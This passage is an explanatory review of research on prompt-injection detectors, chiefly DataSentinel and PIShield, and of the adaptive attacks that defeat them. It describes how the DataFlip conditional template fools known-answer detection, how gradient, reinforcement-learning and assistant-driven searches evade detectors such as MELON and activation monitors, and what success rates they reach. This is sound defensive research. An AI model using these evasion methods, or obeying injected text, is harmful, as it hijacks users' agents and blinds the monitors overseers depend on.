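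Two of the attacks were handwritten. The first told the model to behave differently depending on whether it had been asked to repeat something. The second added a request to complete the original task. DataSentinel caught every text from both attacks, for all seven types of user task.

The third attack used a gradient search that could change the entire text. It had white-box access to both models but not to the key, so the search used random keys instead. After 50 steps, DataSentinel still missed 0% to 6% of the texts for six of the user tasks. Weak attacks don't explain these low miss rates, because when detection is ignored, the third attack produced the intended response from the protected model at least 75% of the time.

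The seventh user task was sentiment analysis itself, and there DataSentinel missed 87%. Liu and colleagues explain that when the attacker and the user want the same kind of task done, the attacker can make the model give the wrong answer by altering the data, without adding an instruction, and DataSentinel checks only for instructions. They list this as a limitation, and it could matter in practice because some attacks on agents also work within the user's task. In Ma and colleagues' banking example, the user asked the agent to pay a bill and the attacker only had to change where the money went.

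### The key is in plain view

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Wisconsin-Madison found a more basic problem. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, they point out that the detecting model reads the key and the suspect text in the same prompt. The attacker doesn't know the key, but the injected text can refer to the surrounding prompt, so it can ask for one thing when the detector's instruction is present and another when it isn't. The detecting model returns the key, and the protected model, which never sees the detector's instruction, carries out the attack.

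Choudhary and colleagues split the miss rate into two parts:

P(miss) = ε₁ + ε₂

The first, ε₁, is the chance that the detecting model ignores the injection and repeats the key as instructed. The second, ε₂, is the chance that it follows the injection, which in this attack also produces the key. DataSentinel's training lowers ε₁ by making the model more likely to follow injected text, but this raises ε₂. If the model always followed one instruction or the other, ε₁ and ε₂ would add up to 1 and every attack would evade detection, regardless of training.

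The resulting attack, DataFlip, is a single handwritten template. It needs no search and no access to either model's weights, although Choudhary and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the wording of the detector's instruction. They tested it on the trained detector that DataSentinel's designers released, with 600 texts for each injected task. The last two columns show how well Claude 4 Sonnet, one of four protected models, completed the attacker's task.

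| Injected task | Caught by DataSentinel | Attack success, no detector | Attack success, with DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate sentences | 11.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% |
| Correcting grammar | 2.5% | 51.7% | 50.3% |
| Detecting hate speech | 1.3% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 12.7% | 85.3% | 74.2% |
| Sentiment analysis | 6.3% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Detecting spam | 5.0% | 89.0% | 84.3% |
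| Summarising | 53.5% | 35.8% | 14.4% |

The success rates also fall when Claude obeys the injection but does the injected task badly. Claude was right 96% of the time when asked directly to judge sentiment, so a success rate of 88.8% is close to the highest any attack could achieve.

Summarising is the exception, probably because it was the task used in training. The detecting model may have learned to summarise whenever a text contained an instruction to do so, regardless of any conditions attached.

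In a separate test, Choudhary and colleagues checked whether the detecting model was obeying the injection or ignoring it. They asked it to return the key followed by a particular word that appeared only in the injected instruction. With 500 random keys, it did so 94.8% of the time.

They also conclude that DataSentinel's training made the detector worse, which is only partly fair. The untrained Mistral model missed only 4.5% to 11.7% of DataFlip's texts, but it also flagged 79% to 100% of clean ones. Training made the detector more usable by almost eliminating these false alarms, but DataFlip defeated the trained version.

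Choudhary and colleagues doubt that the method can be repaired. The designers could train the detecting model on texts like DataFlip's, but an attacker can word the same condition in endless ways, and the model would have to learn to obey injected instructions except when they ask for the key. Hiding the wording of the detector's instruction might not help either, since the attack could look for signs of the user's task instead. The team didn't retrain DataSentinel to test these arguments. The 53.5% for summarising is some reason to think that broader training would catch more attacks, though perhaps not enough to rely on.

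### Why the designers' attacks missed the flaw

The first attack that DataSentinel's designers wrote by hand was conditional, like DataFlip, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the two have a similar structure. When the injected task was sentiment analysis, DataSentinel caught all of the designers' conditional texts but only 6.3% of DataFlip's.

This is probably because DataFlip refers much more specifically to the detector's instruction and contains nothing except the attack, whereas the designers added theirs to genuine data. An attacker can leave out genuine data when writing a whole email or web page, but may not be able to remove it when planting a sentence in someone else's document. Liu and colleagues tried one wording of the conditional idea, and its failure was weak evidence about other wordings.

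The gradient search missed the flaw, although its objective rewarded any text that made the detecting model repeat an arbitrary key while the protected model did the attacker's task, as DataFlip does. The search replaced tokens to reduce the loss a little at each step. A conditional sentence probably does nothing useful until most of it is in place, so the search was unlikely to find one this way. It also ran for only 50 steps. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives 500 as the usual number for this method, and describes gradient attacks on language models as unreliable even so.

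The attacker in DataSentinel's training was even weaker. It had 30 steps in total and could change only a short string, which ended up as gibberish. Training against the worst possible attack protects a detector only if the training can find something close to it. Liu and colleagues named stronger adaptive attacks as a subject for future work.

### Attacks found by other methods

Nasr and colleagues got past DataSentinel differently, by training the attacking model with reinforcement learning, as in RL-Hammer. They used two of the designers' tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The user asked for one, and the attack had to make the protected model do the other.

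The attack evaded DataSentinel in every case, and the model reached more than 80% accuracy on the attacker's task in both directions, about as high as with no defence. In the example Nasr and colleagues print, the text presents the attacker's task as the main one and the user's as a step towards it, instead of telling the model to drop the user's task. They think this kind of redefinition is very hard to detect. The test covered only two simple tasks, but the attack didn't depend on DataFlip's conditional trick, so a fix for DataFlip might not have stopped it.

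The conditional trick did appear in their attack on MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice and compares the tool calls. In the second run, MELON replaces the user's request with a request for a summary. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. When the researchers gave the search a full description of MELON, it soon produced texts whose effect depended on whether the model was summarising, and success rose to 95%. A language model that can read about a defence can therefore find a logical gap that a token-by-token search would probably miss.

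*Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, used coding assistants such as Claude Code to attack DataSentinel, MELON and a third defence called DRIFT. The assistants read each defence's code, identified its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks in ordinary language. Attack success rose by up to 50 to 60%, though the abstract gives no separate figure for DataSentinel. An attacker with such an assistant might not need to work out the flaw themselves.

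*PromptShield* (2025) reports a smaller test of its own research detector, which is unrelated to Microsoft's Prompt Shields. The detector is built on models trained to follow instructions, so its designers checked whether a text could tell it what verdict to give. They tried two wordings of this request on 200 handwritten injections. The one asking for a phrase never worked, and the one asking for a number worked 11.4% of the time. The designers call this strong robustness, but the success rate differed enough between the two wordings that a third could well have done better.

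### One loss for evasion and one for obedience

Jia and colleagues, most of whom had designed DataSentinel, urge designers to make a "best-effort attempt" to adapt attacks to their own defences. For detectors, they propose a search that minimises a combined loss:

L = E + α·H

E is small when the detector labels the text clean, and H is small when the protected model gives the response the attacker wants. The search balances the two with a weight α, because using only E could produce a harmless text and using only H could produce an obvious attack.

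Attention Tracker, the detector Jia and colleagues attacked this way, computes a focus score that measures how strongly a model attends to the user's instruction while it processes the data. A low score suggests that something in the data has drawn attention away from the instruction, so an attack has to keep the score high to evade detection. They print the evasion term with a minus sign. This contradicts their general definition of the term but has the right effect if the term is the focus score itself.

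The researchers set α to 0.01, and the search raised Attention Tracker's miss rate to as much as 96% on one benchmark and 100% on the other. They explain that replacing some words of the injected instruction made the text appear to contain no clear instruction, but the model still followed the instruction.

The search was not tried on Prompt Guard 1. That classifier had already flagged most clean texts, so an attack would have added little evidence that it was a poor detector.

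### PIShield and the claim that evasion defeats itself

Three of DataSentinel's designers later worked on *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a detector without a secret key. It runs the suspect text through Llama 3.1 8B and takes the activations, the numbers the model computes internally, at the last token from one of the middle layers. A linear classifier, trained on 10,000 clean and 10,000 contaminated texts, then decides whether the text contains an instruction. This takes about 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.75 for DataSentinel.

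In its designers' tests, PIShield flagged 0.5% of clean texts on average and missed 1.4% of attacks. DataSentinel did much worse in these tests than in its own paper, which had used mostly short texts. It flagged every clean text in two collections of long documents and missed 38% and 44% of the attacks in two outside collections.

PIShield's low false positive rate may not hold for email either. Its designers trained it on clean texts without instructions and acknowledge that it may flag legitimate instructions, which are common in office correspondence.

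Zou and colleagues also attacked PIShield with a loss that gave equal weight to evading the detector and making the protected model follow the injected instructions. They had white-box access to both the detector and the protected model, and ran the search for 100 steps. PIShield missed 2 of 400 texts. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two goals may be "inherently contradictory", because changes that make the model follow the injection also make the injection easier to detect.

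The argument has some force because a model presumably has to represent an injected instruction internally as an instruction to follow it, and PIShield is built to detect that representation. Text that avoids creating it might evade the detector but would have no effect. PIShield also avoids the flaw in DataSentinel because it doesn't rely on text generated by the detecting model. Choudhary and colleagues recommended that future detectors examine a model's internal processing.

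Liu and colleagues had already tested StruQ and SecAlign, two models trained to ignore injected instructions, using each as both the detecting model and the protected model in ordinary known-answer detection. A gradient attack evaded detection 99% of the time with StruQ and 95% with SecAlign, but only 5% and 4% of the texts that got through made the model complete the injected task. A model that ignores an injection will repeat the key, so the text passes detection, but the model will usually ignore the attacker's request too.

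The conflict is less convincing when the detector uses a different model from the one it protects, or when the two read the text in different contexts. Zou and colleagues propose using a small open model to protect a closed one such as GPT-4. An attacker then needs a text that the large model treats as an instruction and the small one doesn't. Even when both models are the same, PIShield examines the data without the user's request, while the protected model reads the data and request together. The same words can have a different effect in the two contexts, as DataFlip's did.

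When DataSentinel's designers tested it with a gradient attack, the protected model usually obeyed the text but the detector nearly always caught it. Here too, evading the detector seemed to conflict with making the model comply. DataFlip then did both, which shows that a failed search for such an attack is weak evidence of a conflict. On sentiment analysis, the attack's success rate with Claude was 93.8% across all texts and about 95% among those that passed the detector, so evasion did not visibly reduce success. Attention Tracker is a second counterexample, because every text that evaded it also made the model comply.

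Other studies did find that attacks became less effective when they were made harder to detect. Biswas's innocent-looking rewrites worked less often than the originals, and Ma and colleagues' attacker did worse when it concentrated on evading PIGuard. These results support a trade-off in some settings. An inherent contradiction is a much stronger claim, since it would mean that no text could both evade a detector and succeed as an attack.

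Zou and colleagues' experiment can't settle whether evading PIShield conflicts with making the protected model obey. They report how many texts PIShield missed but not how often the model obeyed, so the search may have failed at both goals. A better test would run the search for evasion alone, then for obedience alone, and then for both. If the search achieved each goal separately but never both together, even when run longer and with different methods, the case for a conflict would be much stronger.

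Other detectors that read activations have failed against an adaptive attack. The paper *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections* targets the approach used in TaskTracker, which compares a model's activations before and after it processes outside text. The attack adds one short, reusable string to the injection without changing the instruction. It evaded the detectors about 99 to 100% of the time, even when the verdict combined votes from detectors at several layers. This rate doesn't measure how often the model still followed the injected instruction.

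PIShield looks for an instruction in the text, whereas the other detectors measure a change of task. But like them, it applies a trained classifier to activations that an attacker with the weights can compute. The string that defeated the other detectors shows that an attacker can manipulate such signals without rewriting the instruction. Training those detectors on examples of the attack improved them considerably, but training them on random noise helped little.
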